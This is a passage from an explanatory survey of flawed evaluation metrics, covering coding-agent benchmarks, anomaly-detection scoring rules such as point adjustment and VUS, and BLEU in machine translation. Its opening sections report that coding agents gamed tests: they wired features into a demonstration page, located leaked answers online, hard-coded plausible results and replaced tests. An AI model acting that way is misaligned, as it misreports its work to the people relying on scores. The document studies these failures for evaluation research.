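Accurate tests can also miss what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programmers could reuse. The evaluator's 222 tests needed a working page to click on, so they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

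In six runs, agents without access to the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries and passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 12 other runs, agents could run the tests while working but saw only each test's name and result. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 11, the agent had built at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent passed 221 tests with a single file and no library.

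To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the unused library code. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, while disabling a library that was in use made 12 of the 29 fail. With only 18 runs, the study can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a nearly perfect score can come with a less useful product than a score of 160.

### The benchmark loses its standing

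In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It cited the overly strict tests described earlier and contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. It did not cite lenient tests. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests required details missing from the instructions. In its written reasoning on one of these tasks, the model reproduced from memory the name of a required setting that appeared in the software's release notes.

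Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then reported in July that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too. Yu and colleagues had already found weak tests in Pro. On a sample of 150 tasks, their extra tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points. The drop on the full benchmark would be smaller, because the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

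Repairs to SWE-Bench Pro have mostly addressed tests that were too strict. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a corrected version called SWE-Bench Pro Verified revises 102 of the 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. The corrections started from publicly reported problems, which may explain the imbalance, since developers have more reason to report a test that rejects a working patch than one that accepts a broken patch.

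### Whether published scores came from these faults

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% or close to it on six well-known benchmarks without solving a single task, as Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. Such failures occur mainly because the test environment doesn't keep the agent away from the grading system, rather than because of the scoring rule. They prove that agents could have cheated, but not that any agent on the leaderboard did.

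*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) helps address this objection by recording separately, for each run, whether a shortcut existed, whether the agent used it and whether the final score was misleading. A score can mislead even if the agent never looked for a shortcut, because the evaluator may have made a mistake.

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used language models to search part of the logs for suspicious behaviour. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The researchers also discarded the results of an agent distributed with τ-bench because its worked examples included real test tasks. Agents do take shortcuts in ordinary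 use, but the eight leaked answers are far too few to explain the scores as a whole.

The objection is strong against the 100% score on SWE-Lancer, which required an agent to replace the tests. It is weak against the SWE-bench audits, because those examined the patches behind the published scores. τ-bench falls in between. An agent can benefit from doing nothing without intending to cheat, but Zhu and colleagues didn't report how many real agents had passed the refund tasks that way. Kapoor and colleagues have published logs that include airline tasks, so other researchers could count how often an agent passed without looking up the booking.

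## 2022–2026: The replacement metrics are tested in their turn

Researchers who accepted that random numbers could outscore real detectors under point adjustment still needed a way to score detectors. Plain F1 heavily penalizes a detector that raises its alert slightly early or flags only the start of a long fault. Several alternatives came into use, some of which predated the refutation of point adjustment. Each could be checked with the same test that had discredited point adjustment, which is to see what score a detector with no skill gets.

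### What each replacement credits

Kim and colleagues proposed the smallest change, PA%K, which applies the adjustment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of an anomalous segment. With K at 20, it must flag 200 points of a 1,000-point anomaly before the other 800 count as detected. Random flags can meet that condition only if they cover about a fifth of the whole series. At 5% prevalence, this gives a recall near 1 but a precision of only 0.21, so F1 is about 0.35, compared with 0.95 under the original rule. The protection is weaker for short anomalies, since a single flag covers 20% of a five-point segment. PA%K also abandons the original reason for adjusting, because a detector that raises one prompt alert and then stops flagging gets no extra credit.

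Garg and colleagues' rule, described earlier, measures recall by event and precision by point. Random flags can hit every anomalous event, but when 5% of points are anomalous, their precision stays near 0.05, which limits F1 to about 0.095.

Range-based precision and recall, introduced in 2018, score each stretch of time separately and average the results. The recall for one anomaly is α*E* + (1 − α)*CO*. *E* is 1 if the detector found the anomaly at all, *O* is the share of the anomaly it covered, optionally weighted by position, and *C* is a penalty factor for splitting the detection into pieces. Precision treats flagged stretches similarly, without the *E* term. The user must choose the weights, and some choices produce odd results. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), a detector that flags only the first of 12 anomalous points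 scores 0.15. One that misses the first point and flags the second and fourth scores 0.23, although its alert is later and split in two.

Affiliation precision and recall, introduced in 2022, measure the distance between flags and anomalies instead of their overlap. The evaluator divides the series into one zone per anomaly, with borders halfway between neighbouring anomalies. Precision measures how close the flags in a zone are to its anomaly, and recall measures how close the anomalous points are to the nearest flag. A flag placed at random has a precision of about 0.5. If random flags are scattered over the whole series, every anomalous point is also near a flag, so recall is close to 1 and F1 is about 0.67.

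Volume under the surface (VUS) extends the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves. Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues (2022), in *Volume Under the Surface*, designed it to change little when an alert comes slightly early or late. In their example, a shift of a quarter of the anomaly's length moved the precision-recall area between 0.75 and 0.50. They add a buffer of length ℓ/2 to each side of every anomaly. A point in the buffer, at distance *d* from the anomaly, gets the label √(1 − *d*/ℓ) instead of 0. If ℓ is 20, a flag five points early counts as 0.87 of a true positive and 0.13 of a false one. A flag ten points early counts as 0.71 of a true positive, and a flag 11 points early is an ordinary false alarm. The method also multiplies recall by the share of anomalies that the detector touched. Repeating the calculation for every buffer length up to a maximum turns the curve into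 a surface. The volume under it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is VUS-ROC or VUS-PR.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared more than 20 scoring rules on synthetic series and three real benchmarks. They ran four genuine detectors, from a simple linear model to neural networks, and three kinds of random prediction. These are the average scores for the rules above:

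| Scoring rule | What earns credit | Genuine detectors | Random predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point adjustment | One flag in an anomaly | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| PA%K | K% of an anomaly | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Event recall, point precision | Each anomaly touched | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Range-based F1 | Share of each stretch covered | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Affiliation F1 | Closeness to an anomaly | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| VUS-ROC | Ranking, with a buffer | 0.87 | 0.51 |
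| VUS-PR | Ranking, with a buffer | 0.67 | 0.06 |

Random predictions scored only 0.43 under point adjustment here because they flagged points at about the true anomaly rate, far more often than would maximise the score. The Numenta benchmark's scoring rule, which rewards early alerts, was the worst at separating genuine detectors from random ones, with scores of 0.297 and 0.293.

### A benchmark picks VUS-PR

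Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series from 40 datasets. To choose a scoring rule for its main ranking, they tested ten rules on invented cases. In one, the detector's only alert ended before the anomaly began. VUS-ROC gave this near miss 0.54 and a random output 0.72, wrongly ranking the random output higher. Affiliation F1 gave them 0.95 and 0.70, so even the random output scored well. They chose VUS-PR, which gave them 0.13 and 0.09 and was also the least sensitive to shifts in time. Paparrizos had co-invented VUS, so the choice was not an independent endorsement.

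They then compared 40 detectors: 25 statistical methods, ten neural networks and five foundation models, which are large models trained in advance on many kinds of data. Sub-PCA, which applies principal component analysis to short windows of a series, performed best on series that track a single variable. Statistical methods took eight of the top 12 places. Liu and Paparrizos note that researchers had overlooked Sub-PCA for years as a basic baseline.

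Neural networks did better on series with several measurements. The published ranking puts a convolutional network first, OmniAnomaly second and PCA third, but the paper's text puts the two networks second and third. Simple networks generally beat transformers, the more elaborate design that Anomaly Transformer uses. Foundation models detected isolated anomalous points well but gave noisy ratings on long anomalies, and point adjustment rewards noisy ratings.

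This comparison covers far more data than the earlier ones, and Liu and Paparrizos tuned every method on separate series. Their data may still favour established methods, because for part of the collection they kept the series on which existing detectors scored best. Anomalies that only a new kind of method could find may therefore be missing.

### Lyu's audit

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, July 2026) put the replacement metrics through a deliberately hostile test. It audited 12 scoring rules, with point adjustment as a control. The main data were the 250 series in Wu and Keogh's UCR archive, each of which contains one anomaly. The median anomaly is 101 points long, and the median prevalence is 0.34%.

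For every series, Lyu generated 41 outputs with no skill:

- ten sets of independent random numbers;
- ten random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step;
- ten single spikes in random places;
- ten regular trains of spikes;
- one constant.

Lyu compared no-skill outputs with six real detectors, including PCA and other well-known classical methods. A scoring rule failed on a series if the best of N no-skill outputs scored at least 90% as high as the best real detector. Lyu called a rule "gameable" if it failed on at least a quarter of the series.

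| Scoring rule | Failures, one attempt | Failures, best of 10 | Failures, best of 41 | Median score of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
| ROC area | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | 0.02 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 0.05 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |
| Precision-recall area | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.006 |
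| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.009 |

With one attempt, every replacement metric's failure rate stays well below the 25% line. Affiliation F1 crosses that line with the best of three attempts, and with the best of 41 it fails more often than point adjustment, which fails on about 76% of series. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR come in the same software package, but VUS-ROC fails on 131 series where VUS-PR does not, and the reverse never happens.

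On the series where affiliation F1 or the ROC measures failed, the best real detectors already scored between 0.97 and 1, so a stronger set of detectors would not have prevented the failures.

### Why the best ROC area climbs

A random walk changes slowly, so it gives all 101 points in the anomalous stretch nearly the same rating. Its ROC area then depends on where that stretch ranks among the normal points. If every position is equally likely, the area exceeds 0.9 one time in ten. The chance that at least one of ten walks exceeds 0.9, calculated the same way as pass@k, is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, compared with the 60% Lyu measured.

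The ROC areas of independent random numbers vary much less. Chance variation mostly cancels out over 101 points, so the standard deviation is only about 0.03, and the best of 41 would be around 0.56. The random walks therefore account for nearly all the success on the ROC measures. Only ten of the 41 attempts were random walks, so the success rate could rise above 60%. By the same rough calculation, 41 walks would succeed on almost every series.

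The same luck adds very little to the area under the precision-recall curve. In a series of 30,000 points with a 100-point anomaly, a walk might happen to rank the anomaly just below the top tenth of the normal points. The ROC area would be 0.9. But about 3,000 normal points would rank above the anomaly, so precision would never exceed 100/3,100, or 3%, and the precision-recall area would be about 0.02. The best real detector typically scored 0.51. To reach 90% of that score, the walk would have to rank fewer than 50 normal points above the anomaly.

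Affiliation F1 fails for a different reason, which is that a single random attempt already scores 0.68 and can reach 0.9 with a little luck. It also hardly penalises alerts in the wrong place. Lyu shifted the true labels by four times the median anomaly length and scored the result as if it came from a detector. On a typical series, its affiliation F1 was still at least 98% of the best score from a real detector. The ROC measures tolerated a shift of twice the anomaly length, and most of the other measures tolerated only half the anomaly length.

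### Exceptions

Lyu repeated the audit on five more benchmarks, though one of them, PSM, supplied only a single series. No rule reached the 25% line with one attempt on any of them. With the best of 41, the failure rates varied a good deal:

| Benchmark | Median prevalence | Affiliation F1 | VUS-ROC | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | 0.34% | 98% | 60% | 8% |
| SMAP (satellite) | 2.1% | 85% | 42% | 5% |
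| SMD (servers) | 3.3% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 6.6% | 77% | 41% | 9% |
| NAB (Numenta) | 10.0% | 60% | 62% | 25% |

Lyu attributes the low rates on the server data to strong real detectors. The number of anomalies probably matters as well, because the server data have about 12 anomalous segments per machine and a random walk would have to rank all of them highly. Paparrizos and colleagues count between one and two anomalies per series on average in their versions of SMAP, MSL and NAB.

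Even the resistant rules reached the line on NAB, where VUS-PR failed on 25% of the series, PA%K on 25% to 29% and range-based F1 on 35%. High prevalence helps explain this. When 10% of points are anomalous, a walk that ranks them just below the top tenth of the normal points gets a precision-recall area of about 0.33, rather than 0.02. But prevalence can't be the whole explanation, since VUS-PR failed on only 9% of the series in MSL, where prevalence is 6.6%. NAB also has only 52 series, so 25% means 13 of them.

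Range-AUC-PR, a forerunner of VUS-PR with one fixed buffer, is a further exception that deserves more attention than Lyu gives it. It failed on 52% of the UCR series. Lyu dismisses this because the real detectors scored below 0.6 on every one of those series. But the most successful no-skill output was the constant, and the typical best no-skill score was 0.51, against 0.01 for random numbers. The likely cause is the way the program draws the curve. A constant gives only two points, one at zero recall and perfect precision and the other at full recall and almost no precision, and the area under the straight line between them is about 0.5. That would exceed 90% of a real detector's score whenever that score was below about 0.56, which fits the failures Lyu found. A constant scores the same on every run, so one attempt is enough to exploit this fault. The fault is not apparent in the single-attempt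 figures because the constant is only one of the 41 outputs in the pool.

### Best-of-N reporting in practice

Lyu describes picking the best random seed as "endemic" in machine learning but doesn't measure how common it is. The audit also assumes an extreme form of it, choosing the best attempt separately for each series. Someone who ran the whole UCR archive 41 times and published the best run would gain far less, because good and bad luck cancel over 250 series. For random walks, the average ROC area would rise from 0.50 to only about 0.54. The high failure rates are therefore a warning about choosing seeds or settings series by series, and about papers that test on a handful of series, not an estimate of how inflated published results are.

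Recent practice is mixed. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) and *LEAP* (2026) both use VUS-PR as their main score, and *LEAP* reports point-adjusted F1 only as a diagnostic. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) relies on VUS-ROC to test how corrupted data affects detectors, but it uses the same three seeds for every method, which leaves little room to pick a favorable seed.

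Oracle selection of thresholds has continued under the replacement metrics. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) follows the TSB-AD protocol, which computes each threshold-dependent score at the threshold that maximizes it. Lyu also used the best thresholds for the main results, then repeated the test with a fixed threshold. Affiliation F1 still failed on 66% of series, while plain F1 failed on 9% and range-based F1 on 8%.

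The choice of scoring rule also affects which detector ranks first. The rules ranked Lyu's six real detectors in mostly similar orders, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.68. But even among the rules that Lyu recommends, the top detector differed on 63% of series, though six detectors are too few to draw a strong conclusion from that figure.

### Who had tested these rules before

Most of the earlier evidence that the replacement scoring rules worked came from their inventors. Kim and colleagues tested their own rule, PA%K, and affiliation and VUS were likewise tested by the people who proposed them. A 2024 paper on a detector called SimAD reported that random output gets about 0.7 under affiliation F1, but that paper also proposed a rival rule. Sørbø and Ruocco were not promoting a rule of their own, but they compared the rules' properties and did not check whether random output could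 score as well as real detectors.

Lyu acknowledges that Yang and colleagues had already shown that random predictions inflate some of these scores, but doesn't count their study as independent, on the grounds that its lead author, Kaixiang Yang, also worked on SimAD. These may be two people with the same name. Yang and colleagues' taxonomy lists its Kaixiang Yang at Yunnan University. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by SimAD's first author, lists a Kaixiang Yang at South China University of Technology.

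### Finding events or covering points

A scoring rule needs more than resistance to noise. *DQE* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules based on coverage undervalue a detector that finds many separate events. It compares two detectors on a series with five anomalies. The first flags one anomaly in full and misses the other four, while the second flags a small part of each of the five.

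| Scoring rule | One anomaly in full | A small part of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| PA%K | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| VUS-PR | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Range-based F1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| DQE | 0.20 | 1.00 |

An operator who needs to know about every fault would want the detector that found all five. Affiliation F1, the weakest rule in Lyu's audit, scores that detector clearly higher, while VUS-PR gives the two detectors nearly the same score.

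The conflict between finding anomalies and covering them also occurs with real detectors. *CLOSURE* (2026) tested a combination of two methods on 36 anomalies in server data. The combination found 26 of them, while the methods alone found 18 and 19. But it flagged at least half of the points in only four anomalies, compared with five for one of the methods alone.

DQE, the rule that Li and colleagues propose, gives each anomaly three scores between 0 and 1. The capture score is 1 if the detector flagged any point in the anomaly. The near-miss score depends on alerts just outside it, and the false-alarm score falls as flags further away become longer or more scattered. The combined score is

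√((capture + near miss) / 2 × false alarms)

averaged over all thresholds and anomalies. One flag earns full capture credit, as it does under point adjustment, but a long anomaly counts no more than a short one and scattered flags are costly. Random output should therefore do badly. Li and colleagues report that it does, but they are again testing their own rule, and Lyu's audit did not include it. In their tests affiliation F1 changed least when alerts shifted in time, but Li and colleagues discount it, along with VUS-ROC, for penalising false alarms too little. With those two set aside, VUS-PR was the steadiest. It was also the least steady rule when the share of anomalous points changed.

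*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in VUS, which co-authors Paparrizos and Boniol had helped invent. On TSB-AD, random ratings had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points, because a wider buffer makes more of the series count as partly anomalous. The paper's revised measure, AutoVUS, chooses a buffer for each anomaly and detector by looking for the largest gain over the score random ratings would get, which lowers the random score to 0.04.

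AutoVUS can also separate detectors with similar VUS-PR scores. In one example, two detectors scored 0.689 and 0.608 on VUS-PR. On AutoVUS, the one whose ratings rose only near the anomalies scored 0.605, and the one that also raised a false alarm scored 0.261.

### Publishing the no-skill score with its number of runs

A rule that resists noise on one dataset can fail on another, as VUS-PR did on NAB, so a developer has to measure the no-skill score on the data at hand. The number of attempts belongs beside it. Lyu's medians on the UCR archive show how much difference that number makes:

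| Scoring rule | Random numbers, average | Best of 41 no-skill attempts | Best real detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| VUS-PR | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

A VUS-ROC of 0.92 is no better than the score of the luckiest of 41 useless outputs, although it looks excellent next to 0.60. On a typical series, none of the useless outputs came close to a VUS-PR of 0.47, even though that score looks mediocre.

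The no-skill system should get as many attempts as the detector, and the evaluator should select among them in the same way. A developer who kept the best of ten seeds on each series should compare it with the best of ten no-skill outputs on that series. Those outputs should include a random walk and a constant as well as independent random numbers, because the random walk and the constant each exposed a fault that random numbers alone would not have revealed.

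## 2018–2026: How such rules spread and why refutation does not end them

By the end of 2022, the proof that random numbers score well under point adjustment was public and researchers had several replacements to choose from, but many kept using the rule.

### Point adjustment after 2022

Bhattacharya et al. (2024) observed in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detector* that research on time-series foundation models still relied on point adjustment. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) called point adjustment the usual practice in the field, then reported Kim and colleagues' finding that random scores beat most detectors under it. Sarfraz and colleagues wrote that almost all recent deep-learning methods used the adjustment, often without clear disclosure. Liu and Paparrizos complained in the same year that researchers had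 "largely ignored" the field's flawed datasets and measures.

By 2026 some specialists thought the problem was mostly over. Lyu writes that the refutation reshaped the field and that the replacement metrics are now the reporting standard. Zhong and colleagues attribute reliance on adjusted F1 to "earlier benchmarks" but still strongly advise against using it. These are the impressions of experts, several of whom were proposing a replacement. Nobody appears to have counted anomaly detection papers by scoring rule and year, so the size of the decline is unknown.

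*PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) removes point adjustment completely and tests its detector on TSB-AD, the 2024 benchmark that ranks methods by VUS-PR. *No Scale Left Behind*, also from 2026, uses the same benchmark and does not treat adjusted F1 as a primary measure, although the benchmark's software calculates it.

*Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses point adjustment in both of its scores, following "prior work". One score restores the limit on how late the first alert can come, which most researchers had dropped after 2018. The limit is 3 time steps on the Yahoo data and 150 on the Numenta data.

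*Dual-Score Association-Discrepancy Enhancement for Early-Warning Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) modifies Anomaly Transformer to raise alerts earlier. It acknowledges that point adjustment can hide late alarms, but reports adjusted scores along with others because the rule "improves comparability with prior work". For the same reason, it keeps Anomaly Transformer's debatable method of setting the threshold, which uses ratings from the test data.

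### The same reason for opposite rules

*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple linear regression often matches or outperforms neural networks. The paper warns that adjusted F1 can obscure how well a detector finds events, yet the column headed "F1" in its main tables is adjusted F1. For data with a single measured variable, it followed the existing EasyTSAD evaluation protocol for "fairness and comparability". On TSB-AD, it reported VUS-PR instead, for "consistency with prior work". Comparability is thus a reason to keep the rule earlier researchers used on a benchmark, whether that rule is good or bad.

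Yugay and colleagues also report two stricter scores beside the adjusted one. The strictest counts each anomaly once and requires an alert within its first five time steps. On the Numenta data, 19 of the 22 methods have an adjusted F1 above 0.95, but none scores above 0.14 on the strictest measure. Five steps is a severe limit (another paper allows 150 on the same dataset), so the low scores don't prove that the detectors are useless.

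The order of the methods changes too. These are the results on SMAP, the NASA satellite data:

| Method | Adjusted F1 | F1 by event, alert within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 0.952 | 0.015 |
| One Fits All | 0.947 | 0.011 |
| TimesNet | 0.937 | 0.010 |
| KAN-AD | 0.925 | 0.014 |
| ModernTCN | 0.916 | 0.006 |
| CATCH | 0.805 | 0.108 |
| Linear regression, reduced rank | 0.772 | 0.109 |
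| Linear regression, ordinary | 0.772 | 0.109 |

The three methods with the lowest adjusted scores have by far the highest event scores. Two of the three are the regressions that Yugay and colleagues were promoting, so following the convention made their own methods look worse on this dataset.

### What it costs to switch

Researchers who abandon a lenient rule have to publish lower numbers than their competitors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?*, give both kinds of score for several methods on MSL, the Mars rover data. All of them use the best threshold:

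| Method | Adjusted F1 | Plain F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral residual | 0.914 | 0.245 |
| PCA | 0.907 | 0.385 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.892 | 0.323 |
| Random numbers | 0.874 | 0.199 |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.868 | 0.357 |
| The team's full model | 0.857 | 0.351 |

Suppose a researcher develops a detector with a plain F1 of 0.25 on these data, slightly better than the plain score of spectral residual, a classical method. If earlier papers list spectral residual at its adjusted score of 0.914, the new detector appears to score only about a quarter as high. Even PCA, which has the best plain score in the table at 0.385, would look like a failure in a column of adjusted scores.

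The researcher could avoid this by re-scoring every competitor. The original comparison for Anomaly Transformer covered 15 other methods and five datasets, so repeating it would involve 75 combinations, or 225 runs with three random seeds each. Each method also needs working code and sensible settings. Adjusting only the new detector's score takes a few lines of code and makes it comparable with the published table.

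People whose detectors benefit most from the lenient rule have the most to lose from a stricter one. On SWaT, the water treatment data, Sarfraz and colleagues measured an adjusted F1 of 0.895 and a plain F1 of 0.833 for PCA. But the score for MERLIN, a method that searches for unusual stretches of a series, falls from 0.934 to 0.217, almost exactly the plain score of random numbers.

Point adjustment fits what economists call *path dependence*, in which an early choice becomes harder to reverse as more people build on it, even if a better alternative exists. The first researchers to switch have to produce the new comparisons themselves, while everyone who follows can reuse them. But this explanation of researchers' motives is an inference. The papers that keep the rule cite comparability or the needs of operators, and a wish to avoid low scores would be hard to distinguish from a sincere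 wish for comparability.

TSB-AD probably made it easier to stop reporting adjusted scores. It supplied scores for 40 detectors under several rules, so a researcher can compare a new method with many others without publishing an adjusted score. That may explain why both of the 2026 papers that turned away from adjusted F1 used this benchmark, although two papers are very weak evidence.

### Copied scores and reused code

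Copying scores from earlier papers saves the work of running other people's methods, but a fair comparison then requires scoring the new method by the same rule. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* reports published scores for competing methods where they existed and scores from its own runs where they didn't. If the published scores are adjusted, the new method's score must be too.

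Sarfraz and colleagues found papers that compared adjusted scores for some methods with plain scores for others. Their own measurements on SWaT show that this can mislead. MERLIN's adjusted F1 of 0.934 is higher than the plain F1 of 0.810 for GDN, a neural network, but MERLIN's plain F1 is only 0.217.

Refuted numbers can also keep appearing in papers after most people accept the correction. In knowledge-graph completion, researchers soon fixed the treatment of ties, but a 2022 paper still listed the old, inflated scores.

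Shared software has a similar effect, because a researcher who downloads an evaluation script gets its scoring rule without having to choose it. Researchers copied the adjustment function from one project to another and followed Anomaly Transformer's evaluation for several later models. The strongest evidence that such defaults matter comes from machine translation.

### Machine translation, where researchers counted

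Translation researchers have relied on one score, BLEU, since 2002. It measures how many short word sequences in a system's output also appear in a human translation, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. BLEU is a weak metric that often misjudges good translations worded differently from the human one. But its continued use is easier to defend than that of point adjustment, because BLEU doesn't reward random output, which would almost never reproduce whole sequences from the human translation. The comparison is useful because someone counted what translation researchers did.

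*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviews 769 papers that compared at least two translation systems and were published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Reported BLEU | 98.8% |
| Relied on BLEU alone, without another metric or human judges | 74.3% overall, 82.1% in 2019–2020 |
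| Copied scores from earlier papers for comparison | Rare before 2015, nearly 40% in 2019–2020 |
| Tested whether differences in scores were statistically significant | At most 65.0% in any year (2011), with a sharp fall after 2016 |

During the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they presented as better than BLEU. Of these, 89% were never used in a translation paper at these conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers. So a field can have many alternatives, with evidence that they agree more closely with human judges, and still hardly use them.

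Marie and colleagues also showed why copying scores is risky. They took the output of one Japanese-to-English system and changed only how the text was prepared for scoring, such as how punctuation was split from words. Its BLEU score varied from 25.5 to 27.8, a range about twice the 1.1-point gap between the top two systems in the contest that the output came from. Scoring with chrF, which compares sequences of characters, reversed the order of those two systems, and human judges also favored the system that chrF ranked first.

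The rise in copying helps explain the decline in significance tests. The usual tests repeatedly resample the translated sentences to measure how much the difference between two systems' scores varies. A researcher who only copies a score doesn't have the other system's translated sentences, so can't run these tests. In 2019 and 2020, 38 of 218 papers had all the problems that Marie and colleagues looked for. These papers relied on BLEU alone, copied scores without using a standard scoring tool, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data.

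Marie and colleagues assumed that researchers kept using BLEU to keep results comparable, or because they had a feel for what a one-point difference meant. This too is an inference, because Marie and colleagues didn't ask the researchers.

### A repair that kept the name

Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, made a similar count for 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023. BLEU again appeared in 98.8% of them. COMET, a neural network that rates translations and agrees much better with human judges, appeared in 10.4%.

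One reform that did much better was SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018 that standardizes the details of the BLEU calculation so that scores from different papers are comparable. Of the 341 papers that reported BLEU, 183 (54%) referred to it. SacreBLEU let researchers keep a familiar number and improve how they calculated it, whereas COMET required them to learn a new scale. This resembles the repair of ties in knowledge graphs, which left most published scores almost unchanged. Both cases suggest that a correction spreads faster when it preserves old comparisons, but neither was an experiment, and the two reforms also differed in effort and difficulty.

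SacreBLEU also shows how a software default can determine which scoring method researchers use. An evaluator can calculate BLEU by pooling word matches from all sentences or by averaging a separate score for each sentence. Only ten papers named their method. For another 210, Cavalin and colleagues inferred it from the software used, because the two common tools pool matches by default.

The default may matter a great deal. On data from a 2023 contest, the pooled version of BLEU correlated at 0.43 with one set of human ratings, while the averaged version correlated at 0.78. The gap is surprisingly large and comes from a single dataset, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, hundreds of papers used the worse version without their authors weighing the alternatives.

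Practice seems to have changed since then. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, says BLEU was the primary measure in virtually all translation papers until recently, and notes that the field's annual contest has begun to recommend newer metrics alongside it. No count of papers after 2023 appears to exist, so it is unclear how many researchers have followed that advice.

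Some continued use of BLEU is reasonable because it needs only a reference translation. Cavalin and colleagues point out that neural metrics need training data, so they work best for about a hundred languages, while almost 7,000 languages lack enough data even to train a translation system.

### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers can enforce a convention by asking for the usual metrics. In a public collection of reviews from 2017, Marie and colleagues found a reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported METEOR, another translation metric, but not BLEU. They also report that reviewers sometimes ask authors to remove other metrics.

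Reviewers can also push in the opposite direction. *Dual-Score Association-Discrepancy Enhancement* added affiliation, VUS and similar scores to "address reviewer concerns", but kept its adjusted scores as well. Single cases like these can't show which kind of request is more common.

### What predicts the adoption of a benchmark

Scoring rules often spread as part of a benchmark, so it helps to know why researchers choose one benchmark over another. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 language model safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmarks cover attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, malicious instructions hidden in its input, and false statements.

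Nobody records which benchmarks researchers actually run, so Chu and colleagues used citations per day as a substitute, leaving out citations by a benchmark's own developers. They compared this figure with the reputation of the developers and the quality of the code:

- **Reputation.** The correlation with the highest h-index on the team, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written, was 0.71.
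- **Working code.** Papers whose code ran were cited significantly more than papers without accessible code. For code that ran only after repairs, the difference was not significant.
- **Code quality.** Ratings of how well the code was written and maintained had no significant correlation with citations.

Two researchers tried to run every available benchmark, with a limit of four hours for setup and repairs. The code ran without changes for 39% of the benchmarks and after repairs for another 29%. Users may repair the same code in different ways, so two papers can report results on the same benchmark after following different procedures.

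The study fits the idea that reputation and convenience help a benchmark spread whether or not its scores are sound. But it doesn't test this, because Chu and colleagues rated the software and not the scoring rules. Well-known researchers may also produce better benchmarks, and a citation isn't proof of use. The study covers only 31 benchmarks, all in one field, so the result may not apply to anomaly detection. Still, point adjustment spread in a similar way there, at first through papers that shared an author and through code that others could run.

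### Who exposed the faults, and what followed

The faults described so far came to light in similar ways, but the corrections had very different success:

| Fault | Who exposed it | Test | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point adjustment | Kim and colleagues, and separately Garg and colleagues | Random numbers against trained detectors | Partial and slow change |
| Ties counted as first place | Sun and colleagues, and separately the developers of a rule learner with help from colleagues | Different positions for tied answers | Quick adoption in new work, though some old scores survived |
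| Self-correction loops that used the answer key | Huang and colleagues | The same loops without the key | The reported gains became losses |
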